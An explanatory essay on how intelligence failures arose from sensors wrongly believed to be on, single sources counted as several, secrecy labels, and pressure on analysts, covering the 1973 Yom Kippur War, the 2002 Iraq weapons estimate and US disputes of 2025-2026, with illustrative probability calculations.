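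By then they had a warning through another channel. Zamir had flown to London to meet Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and an adviser to Sadat, who was spying for the Mossad. At 3:50 a.m. on Saturday, October 6, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, Meir's military secretary telephoned her with Zamir's message that both countries were about to attack. The army began to call up its reserves. According to the full telegram, the attack would come in the early evening, but it came at about 2 p.m., so the country had roughly ten hours of warning instead of the 48 that its leaders had counted on. Zeira distrusted Marwan, who had previously predicted wars that never happened, but Zamir could take this warning to the prime minister without Zeira's consent.

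### What silence from the devices was worth

Dayan's question on Friday morning shows how a switched-off sensor can do more harm than no sensor. The numbers below are invented, because only a few people know how good the devices were.

Suppose that Dayan, based on everything else he had heard, put the chance of war at 10 percent, and that working devices would detect signs of a coming attack 80 percent of the time and give a false alarm 5 percent of the time when no attack was coming. Out of 1,000 such weeks, the devices would be silent in 20 of the 100 that end in war and 855 of the 900 that end peacefully. War would therefore follow 20 of the 875 silent weeks, so silence would lower the chance of war from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent.

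If the devices are off, they are silent in all 1,000 weeks, 100 of which end in war, so the chance of war is still 10 percent. A leader who wrongly thinks they are on will therefore underestimate the danger more than fourfold, even though he reasoned correctly from what he was told. If he had known there was only an even chance that they were on, silence would have justified lowering his estimate from 10 to 6.4 percent.

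Silence from devices that leaders wrongly believe are working can also cancel out real evidence. For example, if the Syrian deployment and the Soviet evacuation had raised a leader's estimate of the chance of war to 40 percent, that silence would bring it back down to about 12 percent, close to where he had started. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist who has studied the war for decades, thinks something like this happened, because faith in the devices changed how leaders read all other intelligence.

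They were also counting one opinion twice. Elazar reportedly said after the war that he had asked Zeira whether his judgment that war was unlikely drew on the special sources, and that Zeira had said yes. Elazar saw the forecast and the devices' silence as two reasons for calm, but the devices were silent because Zeira's forecast had led him to keep them off. This was an unusually clear case of a shared-source error, since the second source had produced no information.

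With the invented numbers, turning the devices on and getting an alarm would have raised the estimated chance of war from 10 percent to 64 percent. Zeira weighed the risk of losing the devices against what he expected to learn from them. He was sure there would be no war, so he expected to learn very little.

### Did Zeira deceive his superiors?

In *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), Bar-Joseph calls the leaders' confusion over whether the devices were working the missing link between Israel's wealth of intelligence and its failure to mobilize in time. He told Israel Hayom that Zeira knew what his superiors believed and chose not to correct them, but he does not claim to know why. One psychological study suggests that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority, but those traits explain his refusals better than his silence about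 them.

There is fairly strong evidence that the leaders believed the devices were on. Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that they had been off. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the inquiry that he had been completely certain they were on and was shocked to hear otherwise. Dayan testified that his confidence that Egypt could not prepare a war unnoticed had rested largely on the devices. All three had an interest in saying this because they shared responsibility for the failure to mobilize. But Ben-Porat recalled Elazar saying he had twice asked Zeira, in the week before the war, whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said they were.

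Zeira said in his defense, in part, that he had to report only to the chief of staff and was not responsible for what the prime minister or defense minister knew. That does not explain why he failed to tell Elazar, the chief of staff. On that point, he answered that he did not usually pass responsibility up to his superiors. Yitzhak Nebenzahl, a member of the commission, replied, "This is not sport; this is a matter of life and death."

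Zeira also disputed the facts. In 2013 he said he had a document from the operator of the devices showing that they ran from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday and picked up nothing of value. If so, "totally quiet" was true when he said it. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees that the operators were really listening, not just testing the devices, and cites a telegram from Friday afternoon that lists the lines they had targeted. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit in charge of the devices, says that Zeira approved only a technical check, which was to finish before 6 a.m. on Friday, at least three hours before Dayan's question. Digli said the devices were first put to real use at midnight on Friday. These accounts cannot all be right, but even in the one most favorable to Zeira, the devices were off from Sunday until Thursday night, while his superiors thought they were on.

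Accounts also differ on what Israel would have learned by listening earlier. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew Israel might be listening, so they sent the order to switch from exercise to attack in paper envelopes. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, says the devices would have added nothing dramatic and that Zeira had enough warnings without them. Uri Naaman, then a young lieutenant in the unit, remembers that once the devices were fully on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war. Zeira testified that they gave no sign of it until the fighting began. If Kipnis and Shapira are right, the leaders made a second mistake by overrating the devices even when they worked. With a detection rate of 20 percent instead of 80, silence from working devices should have lowered a 10 percent estimate of the chance of war only to about 8.6 percent.

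Adam Raz, an Israeli researcher, goes further and argues in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* that Dayan knew the devices were off. Raz agrees that Zeira deliberately misled Elazar, but rejects the Concept as the explanation. In his account, Dayan opposed using the land captured in 1967 as a bargaining chip. He wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first and Israel to stop them on a new defensive line, which would become a new political and military reality. Dayan did not need to know the hour of the attack for this. Raz says Zeira, who was serving Dayan's policy, kept the information from Meir and Elazar because they wanted to defeat the Egyptian army and use the war to secure peace agreements.

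Raz's theory gives Zeira a motive, which Bar-Joseph's lacks. But a policy that would have made ignorance convenient is not evidence that Dayan knew the devices were off. Dayan told the inquiry that he first learned this from Digli's testimony. His question to Zeira on October 5 is also hard to explain if he already knew, unless he asked it for the benefit of Elazar, who was in the room. Dayan had reason to lie to the inquiry, so Raz may be right, but Bar-Joseph's account is simpler and relies on fewer claims that nobody can check.

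### Whom the Agranat Commission blamed

The Agranat Commission published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed Military Intelligence for clinging to the Concept and called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira, several of Zeira's officers and the general in charge of the southern front. The Jewish Chronicle's *Obituary Major General Eli Zeira* quotes the commission's finding that Zeira showed "great self-confidence and readiness to act as final arbiter in intelligence matters". The commission also wanted the Mossad and the foreign ministry to have their own analysts, to break Military Intelligence's monopoly on assessment. This and other reforms did not prevent the surprise of October 7, 2023. The commission did not recommend removing Meir or Dayan, though Meir resigned within days.

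In *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, Amir Oren (2022) argues that the commission sacrificed the generals to protect the politicians, presenting Meir and Dayan as wholly dependent on Military Intelligence and therefore not at fault if the intelligence was wrong. Yet Meir had told the commission in closed session about Hussein's warning, and the public did not learn of it for another 15 years. Oren also says that Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff on the commission, went easy on Meir because he hoped to join her cabinet, and that he used the inquiry to revive a plan he had helped write in 1963 for reorganizing the intelligence services.

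Oren argues that the leaders had enough warning but misjudged the risk, and that more assessments from more agencies would not have changed their minds. An election was three weeks away, mobilizing would have been costly, and they were confident that the standing army could repel an invasion. Kipnis also puts most of the blame on Meir and Dayan, arguing that they expected Sadat to give secret diplomacy another chance before going to war. Zeira wrote to Agranat that the politicians had been active partners in the misjudgment and were at least as responsible as the soldiers.

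This criticism is persuasive about the commission, which had good reason to ask why a prime minister whom a king had personally warned needed Military Intelligence to interpret the warning. It is less persuasive as an alternative to the explanation based on the devices. The leaders risked relying on the standing army partly because they expected the devices to give them two days' notice before they would need the reserves. And when Marwan's message persuaded them on Saturday morning that war was almost certain, they began to mobilize within hours, even though the election was still just as close. It is harder to say whether they would have mobilized on Wednesday for a 30 or 40 percent risk of war.

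## How source secrecy made the Iraq weapons evidence look stronger

In 1973 Israel's leaders counted Zeira's opinion twice, because they relied on his forecast and then took the silence of devices he had left off as further evidence for it. American officials made the same kind of error about Iraq in 2002. Their October estimate cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but nearly all the reporting came from one man, and the foreign intelligence service that handled him would not let the CIA question him.

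The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, ran to about 90 pages. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), officials were short of time, so they began with passages from existing papers. They sent a draft to the agencies on September 23, held one all-day meeting on September 25 and had final approval on October 1. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council said outsiders would only have formed an "amen chorus", although two of the agencies taking part disagreed with the main argument about Iraq's nuclear program.

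After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team set up to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program since. It found no mobile laboratories. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared these findings with the estimate in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The commission blamed analysts for accepting weak evidence and for not telling readers how little evidence they had, but not for suspecting Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, who had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear program before 1991 and obstructed inspectors.

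### Curveball

In early 2000 a foreign intelligence service, later identified as Germany's, was questioning an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum. He said Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one killed 12 workers. The service passed his answers to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence agency. By September 2001 Defense HUMINT had sent out almost 100 reports from the engineer, code-named Curveball.

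Nobody at Defense HUMINT tried to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Officials there told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the reports was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only whether the plants he described would work and whether his story was consistent. Somebody had to investigate Curveball himself to find out whether he had ever seen such a plant.

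Several people had doubts about Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him for a medical check to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The check was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English. The foreign service had been telling the Americans that they couldn't meet him, partly because he spoke no English. In early 2001 the service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used.

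The biological weapons analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons intelligence, knew about all of this. They still believed Curveball because his account was detailed, technically sound and close to what they already thought. They suggested the wall might be a temporary structure built to fool satellites. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain their mistake, but it did exclude people who might have argued with them, since the CIA did not share its internal messages about Curveball with analysts at other agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had protected its Iraqi weapons sources so well that most analysts with a legitimate need for some of the information never saw it.

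Readers of the estimate knew even less. In December 2000 the agencies had written that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2002 they stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the reporting on mobile plants to multiple sources. They described Curveball as a defector they deemed "credible". The drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically possible, but an ordinary reader would have thought that someone had vetted him.

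At about the time of the estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service had lunch with its representative and asked for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The division chief says he passed this on to three offices. He thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence for the mobile plants. Compartmentalization kept the officers who knew about Curveball's problems from learning how heavily the estimate relied on him, and it also kept those problems from the estimate's readers.

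The argument reached senior CIA staff in December 2002. At a heated meeting, one of the division chief's subordinates said that nobody should rely on Curveball, and a WINPAC analyst defended him. The official who had called the meeting thought the analyst knew the case best, and played down the doubts in his written summary. Secretary of State Colin Powell was then preparing a speech to the United Nations and trying to remove anything doubtful from it. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. Both men deny it. The commission was confident that some version of the doubts reached McLaughlin, but found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Powell, who used Curveball's claims in the speech on February 5, 2003.

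By January 2004 the CIA had travel records showing Curveball was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. His former supervisors had already told investigators that he lost his job in 1995, the year he said the mobile program began. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports two months later, more than a year after the invasion.

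### One source counted as several

Three other people had reported mobile biological facilities, each in a single report. One took back his story in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT warned the other agencies that he was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw his original report or attach the warning to it. An analyst who found the report had to remember the warning and recognize the source, who was not always obvious from the report. By July his claim was circulating again, and it went into the estimate and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the warning attended the meetings where officials checked the speech, but did not realize that the claim came from the source the warning was about.

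For most of the CIA's human intelligence, analysts could not tell whether a series of reports came from one person repeating himself or from several people who agreed.

Four reports justify much more confidence if they are independent than if they all repeat one source. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Iraq has mobile laboratories, or odds of 1 to 4. She then receives a report that would be three times as likely to reach her if the laboratories existed as if they did not. She multiplies her odds by 3, the report's likelihood ratio. Four independent reports of this strength multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, which brings them to 81 to 4, or about 95 percent. If all four repeat one source, she should multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

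| What lies behind the four reports | Odds | Chance that the laboratories exist |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| Two independent sources | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| One source | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| One source who would say the same either way | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Mistaking reports from one source for independent reports can therefore make a claim that is more likely false than true look nearly certain. The calculation slightly undervalues repeated reports, which can add evidence if each gives the analyst new details to check. But a careful liar can also stay consistent, and Curveball's details mostly showed that he understood the engineering.

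Curveball's reports also affected judgments about weapons he had not reported on. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. The reports moved them back toward believing it did, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Readers who treated the estimate's high confidence about chemical weapons as a separate reason for alarm were therefore, to some extent, counting Curveball's reports twice.

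The rest of the chemical case depended heavily on satellite pictures. Analysts thought a certain kind of tanker truck was a sign of chemical weapons, so they interpreted traffic at ammunition depots as chemical shipments. From those shipments they concluded that Iraq had added to its stockpile within the past year. Both inquiries call this layering, which means building one judgment on another without carrying the doubt forward. If each of three such steps has a 70 percent chance of being right when the steps before it are right, the chance that all three are right is about 34 percent. The analysts also didn't know how much more often satellites were photographing the suspected weapons sites. Coverage had more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from more frequent photography.

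Agreement among allies also made the evidence look stronger. Intelligence services often give one another reports without naming the source. Two services relying on the same person can then cite each other as confirmation. The commission thought this sharing was one reason Western services appeared unanimous about Iraq.

### The aluminum tubes

The CIA considered a purchase of metal tubes the strongest evidence that Iraq had a nuclear program. According to The New York Times's account of the Senate findings, the agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong. The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a very hard aluminum alloy, and CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall and leave the gas near the center slightly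 richer in the lighter uranium needed for a bomb.

The government's main nuclear experts, who worked for the Energy Department, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. They agreed that a determined engineer could make a centrifuge rotor from such a tube, but argued that it was too narrow and its wall too thick. Tests at the department's Oak Ridge laboratory showed that a centrifuge with these rotors would work poorly. A prototype Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could separate four to five times as much. Iraq would need to run 10,000 to 14,000 of the inferior machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 or more, and the department noted that no country trying to get the bomb had ever operated that many.

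The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. They said the tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs, named after Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe, and that Iraq had once built aluminum rotors with walls at least as thick. The Energy Department answered that the Beams design had never got beyond a pilot plant, and that the best Zippe machine needed a thinner wall.

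The two sides also disagreed about why Iraq had asked for such exact dimensions. The CIA saw no reason to pay for that much precision in a rocket. Energy's experts agreed that it looked excessive, but said it fell short of what a centrifuge needed. Iraq would also have had to rework the tubes to make rotors, which would have wasted the precision it had paid for. Energy's experts added that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy someone else's design. The estimate treated $17.50 a tube as a price high enough to show that the purchase had special importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less exact tube.

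Comparing the tubes with Iraq's rockets could have settled much of this. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's 81-millimeter Nasser rocket, and Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that the rocket used the same alloy. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to have expertise on rockets, nevertheless called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were meant for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser's dimensions. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in a classified paper in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received it and had no access to the inspectors' information. The commission thought the analysts should have looked harder for this information.

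The center's opinion made the CIA more confident because it seemed to come from independent experts. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser. The agency refused, saying nobody needed the information because the tubes were for centrifuges. By the time Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts were treating evidence against their theory as support for it, and they called Iraq's explanation a cover story.

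Secrecy explains less about the tubes than about Curveball, because the agencies knew they disagreed, and the Energy and State Departments recorded their dissents in the estimate. The drafters weakened the effect of these dissents by counting agencies. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies responsible for intercepts and satellite pictures all said the tubes were for centrifuges. The drafters could therefore attribute that view to "most agencies", even though the main nuclear experts were in the minority.

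Only the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) rejected the broader judgment that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. It thought the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort." The Energy Department voted with the majority but for different reasons, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and the reports about uranium from Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have reached the judgment without the tubes. If the CIA was right that the case depended on the tubes, and Energy was right that the tubes were for rockets, the case failed. But the drafters had counted votes on the conclusion, which every agency except INR supported.

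Warnings about the quality of the evidence were hard to find in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate. It stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before acknowledging, on page 13, that intelligence agencies knew even less about the program than they had before the 1991 war. It also said that Saddam was personally interested in the aluminum tubes. That claim came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers who had attended the same meeting disagreed about whether the foreign officer had said it.

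The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though it found some evidence that didn't fit. Iraq had been accepting cruder tubes from its own factories while it tried to buy precise ones abroad. The CIA had been right to find the precision strange, but the group attributed this mismatch mostly to bureaucracy and fear. The lead engineer had tightened the specifications because he was afraid of being blamed for rejected parts, and others tightened them to look effective.

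### The uranium reports from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. One contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The estimate stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, a concentrated form of it, but that analysts could not confirm whether Iraq had succeeded. The uranium reporting was left out of the estimate's main nuclear judgments, but it still supported one of them, because the Energy Department had relied on it when voting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

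INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", but the words appeared in an annex about the aluminum tubes, far from the passage on uranium, and a hurried reader was unlikely to connect the two. In February 2002 the CIA had already sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to look for evidence of a uranium deal with Iraq. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had come in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, so someone who already suspected Iraq could find support in Wilson's trip. The CIA's report described Wilson only as a contact with excellent access and no established reporting record. This hid his name, but it also kept readers from knowing that the source was a former American diplomat sent by the CIA.

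On October 9, days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. INR soon warned the other agencies that they might be fake. CIA officers who saw the papers did not send copies to headquarters because the embassy had already sent them to the State Department. WINPAC's analysts did not get a set until months later. In January 2003, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officer, asked what evidence there was of a nuclear program besides the tubes, WINPAC cited the uranium and did not mention INR's doubts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials also dropped INR's dissent from some later papers, including a CIA analysis of the weapons declaration that Iraq made in December 2002.

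President George W. Bush referred to African uranium in his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, attributing the claim to the British government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. They contained misspellings, wrong titles and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three original reports were based on the same documents, and withdrew the reports that April. Anyone who had taken the documents as confirmation of the reports was therefore counting one forgery twice. The foreign service had said that it had another source for the deal, but it would not tell the Americans who it was for fear of leaks.

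### What the public saw

On October 4, 2002, the CIA published a white paper, an unclassified version of the estimate. Its editors removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", as Rovner notes in his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. This turned opinions into statements of fact. In the classified text, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about the chemical weapons stockpile before giving a figure for it, and the editors cut that admission too.

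The public version also left out important details of the dissents. Readers learned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the Energy Department's nuclear experts. It omitted INR's view that the evidence did not show a revived nuclear program. A senator who had read the dissents in the classified version could not lawfully describe them in a public debate, although anyone could now quote the majority's conclusions.

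In Britain, officials used secrecy to make thin evidence more persuasive. Before the government published its own dossier on Iraq in September, Prime Minister Tony Blair's staff worried that it would look like a series of bare assertions. One of them, Daniel Pruce, suggested, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better." In his introduction, Blair explained that he could not publish everything without endangering sources. That was a legitimate reason for leaving things out, but it also encouraged readers to imagine stronger unpublished evidence, and they could not check whether it existed.

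### Why a secret label persuades

Pruce's instinct has some experimental support. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether people judge information to be better because it is secret. In their first experiment, participants making recommendations about political candidates in foreign countries gave more weight to information labeled secret than to information labeled public.

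The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Both discussed whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. As the researchers explain in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the government had since released the papers, so participants could read them under either label. Participants thought more highly of a paper's information when it was labeled secret.

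In the third experiment, Travers and colleagues found the same preference with a National Security Council document. People also considered decisions wiser and better reasoned when they believed officials had based them on secret information.

Secret information is sometimes better than public information, so it is not foolish to give weight to a secrecy label. A government that has tapped an enemy's telephone may know things that no newspaper does. But officials classify a document by the harm its release could cause, and a fabricated report that names the same places as a true one can need the same protection. The experiments are better evidence that the label matters than of how much it matters to people who handle secrets every day. These professionals may learn to discount it, and INR's analysts were unconvinced by the uranium reports. But they also know that colleagues elsewhere hold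 material they cannot see, which gives them a reason to assume that stronger evidence supports a weak report, as the CIA division chief did with Curveball.

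## Open pressure on analysts through dismissal and rewriting

The CIA analysts who believed Curveball did so without being threatened, because his story fitted what they already thought. In overt politicization, by contrast, leaders openly discourage a conclusion by ordering a rewrite or by threatening or dismissing the people responsible for it. Critics accused the US government of this several times in 2025 and 2026. The administration replied that it was removing bias that others had introduced.

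### How one dismissal affects other reports

After a leader receives an unwelcome report and someone responsible for it loses their job, other analysts may soften their wording or choose safer subjects without being ordered to. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) cites a textbook by Mark Lowenthal that describes this pattern, in which repeated bad reactions to assessments lead analysts to alter later ones.

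A small risk of dismissal from each report can add up over a career. Suppose an analyst will write 20 unwelcome findings, each with a one in 200 chance of leading to dismissal. The chance of being dismissed at some point is almost 10 percent. The analyst gains little by taking that risk, and few people will notice if the analyst leaves a sentence out.

Pressure on analysts also hurts the leader, because it makes even good news less reliable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an air strike destroyed a factory. Analysts report success 90 percent of the time when the strike destroyed the factory and 20 percent of the time when it did not, so a report of success raises the chance to 82 percent. If fear leads analysts to report success in half the cases where they would have reported failure, a report of success raises the chance to only 61 percent.

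An unexplained dismissal may frighten more analysts than an explained one, because they have to guess which findings could get them dismissed. Before 2001, FBI agents had a similar problem with the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations, and they stayed well away from anything that might end their careers.

Some dismissals are justified. The Agranat Commission called for Zeira's removal in 1974, after the war had proved his forecast wrong and the commission had questioned him about it. Removing an official for a conclusion that nobody has shown to be wrong or badly reasoned is much harder to defend as accountability.

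### The Venezuela memo

In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council about the relationship between Venezuela's government and Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison and had spread to at least seven countries. President Donald Trump was preparing to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The act covers citizens of a country that has a declared war with the United States or is invading it, so it appears to require a link to a foreign government.

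The council concluded in a memo dated February 26 that there was no such control, according to Savage, Barnes and Haberman of The New York Times. On March 15 Trump invoked the act anyway, declaring that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. The newspaper reported the contradiction on March 20, and the Justice Department announced a criminal leak investigation the next day.

On March 24 Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, emailed Michael Collins, the council's acting chairman. Kent said it was necessary to "rethink" the assessment and asked for a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". On April 3 he wrote to a group of officials that they needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. According to a Reuters account carried by bbc.bm, he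 also said Gabbard needed to be "protected" in the rewriting.

Collins began a new assessment and accepted some of Kent's edits, but the main judgment did not change. The April 7 version concluded that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with TDA" (the gang) and was not directing its operations in the United States. One reason was that spy agencies had not found the messages and payments they would expect if the government were directing the gang. The first page of the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) also describes the gang as small, loosely organized cells and reports that the government cleared it from its home prison in 2023.

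The FBI partly dissented. Its analysts accepted the main judgment but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them to destabilize other countries. The analysts relied on interviews with migrants in custody, which most other agencies did not find credible. Emily Harding, who runs the intelligence program at the think tank CSIS, notes in *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* that the migrants had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear, and that agencies tend to overvalue what they collect themselves.

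Harding also gives an innocent explanation for Kent's request. More than a month had passed since the first memo, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had conducted new interviews, and policymakers often ask analysts to look again. Kent's defenders say he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew about the gang. He complained that the draft made it sound as though the government had no connection with the gang, and it was reasonable to ask analysts to check that. He also wrote that some people might see his request as political, "but it's not."

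That explanation covers part of what Kent wrote, but not his wish to keep the document from being used against Gabbard and Trump, since a memo can embarrass a president even if its evidence is up to date. He also wanted more about the effect of President Biden's border policy, which had little bearing on whether Caracas controlled the gang. Gabbard's office called the newspaper's story "false and fabricated".

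Kent was reportedly pleased with the final memo and ordered it declassified. It became public on May 5 through a records request (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources*). A spokesperson for Gabbard's office then told the Washington Examiner that the office backed the assessment that the gang was acting with the Venezuelan government's support, although the memo had concluded nearly the opposite (*Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim that Tren de Aragua is coordinating*).

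On May 13 Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years in intelligence and had served presidents of both parties. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reports that Gabbard's office described the two as opposed to Trump but gave no examples. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that officials cited whistleblower complaints accusing Collins of "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. Harding finds the accusations "extremely difficult to believe."

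The stated reason for the dismissals concerned the officials' loyalty and identified no mistake in their work. New administrations often replace senior officials, however, and the complaints may contain evidence that outsiders have not seen. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence the workforce could only conclude that its jobs depended on agreeing with the president's agenda. Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA into her own office's buildings. Her officials said this would prevent politicization, but it put the council's analysts closer to the office that had asked for the rewrite.

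### The Iran damage report and the security clearances

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump called the program "completely and fully obliterated." A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found that the strikes had set the program back only a few months. The agency had limited confidence in its findings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth fires director of Defense Intelligence Agency*. Someone leaked the assessment, and Trump rejected it. On August 22 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

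The evidence of motive is weaker here than in the Venezuela case, because no known document connects the dismissal to the assessment. Strobel, Robertson and Lamothe report in *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse* that people familiar with the decision initially cited only "loss of confidence". Hegseth had used the same phrase about other officers. He also fired the chief of the Navy Reserve and a Navy SEAL commander that day, so he may have had some other reason to remove Kruse. Still, Trump had attacked the assessment repeatedly, and earlier in August he had fired the official in charge of employment data after a bad jobs report, according to Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025).

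The dismissal could make analysts at the agency more cautious even without proof of Hegseth's motive. That caution is especially damaging to preliminary assessments, which are useful because analysts write them before they are sure. An agency that expects punishment for an early estimate can protect itself by waiting, and leaders will then make their first decisions after a strike without an estimate.

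That same week, the administration revoked the security clearances of some current and former officials. Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب* reports that dozens of people lost clearances under Gabbard, including some who had taken part in investigations of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Losing a clearance can end an intelligence career without a formal dismissal, and it can also affect retired officials who still do classified work. If people lose clearances over work from years earlier, analysts cannot assume they are safe once the leader who disliked a finding has left office.

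Julia Curlee, a former CIA officer, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) that the campaign is teaching people that silence is the only job security. She has a personal stake in the argument because the agency fired her early in Trump's second term, according to PBS's *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence*.

### The CIA's 19 retracted or revised reports

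On February 20, 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 of the agency's reports retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. An internal review led by the CIA's deputy director also found that they fell below the agency's standards and had failed to stay independent of political considerations. Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the agency's work, and that the agency had to correct the record when it found any.

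The agency published redacted versions of three. One, from 2015, concerned pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from 2020, warned that pandemic shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development. The third, from 2021, described women who recruited for violent white extremist groups.

Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the president's daily intelligence brief, read all three for *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian. He found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice. He writes that agencies routinely review old work, but normally do so internally. He thinks analysts learn from a public retraction which judgments bring punishment.

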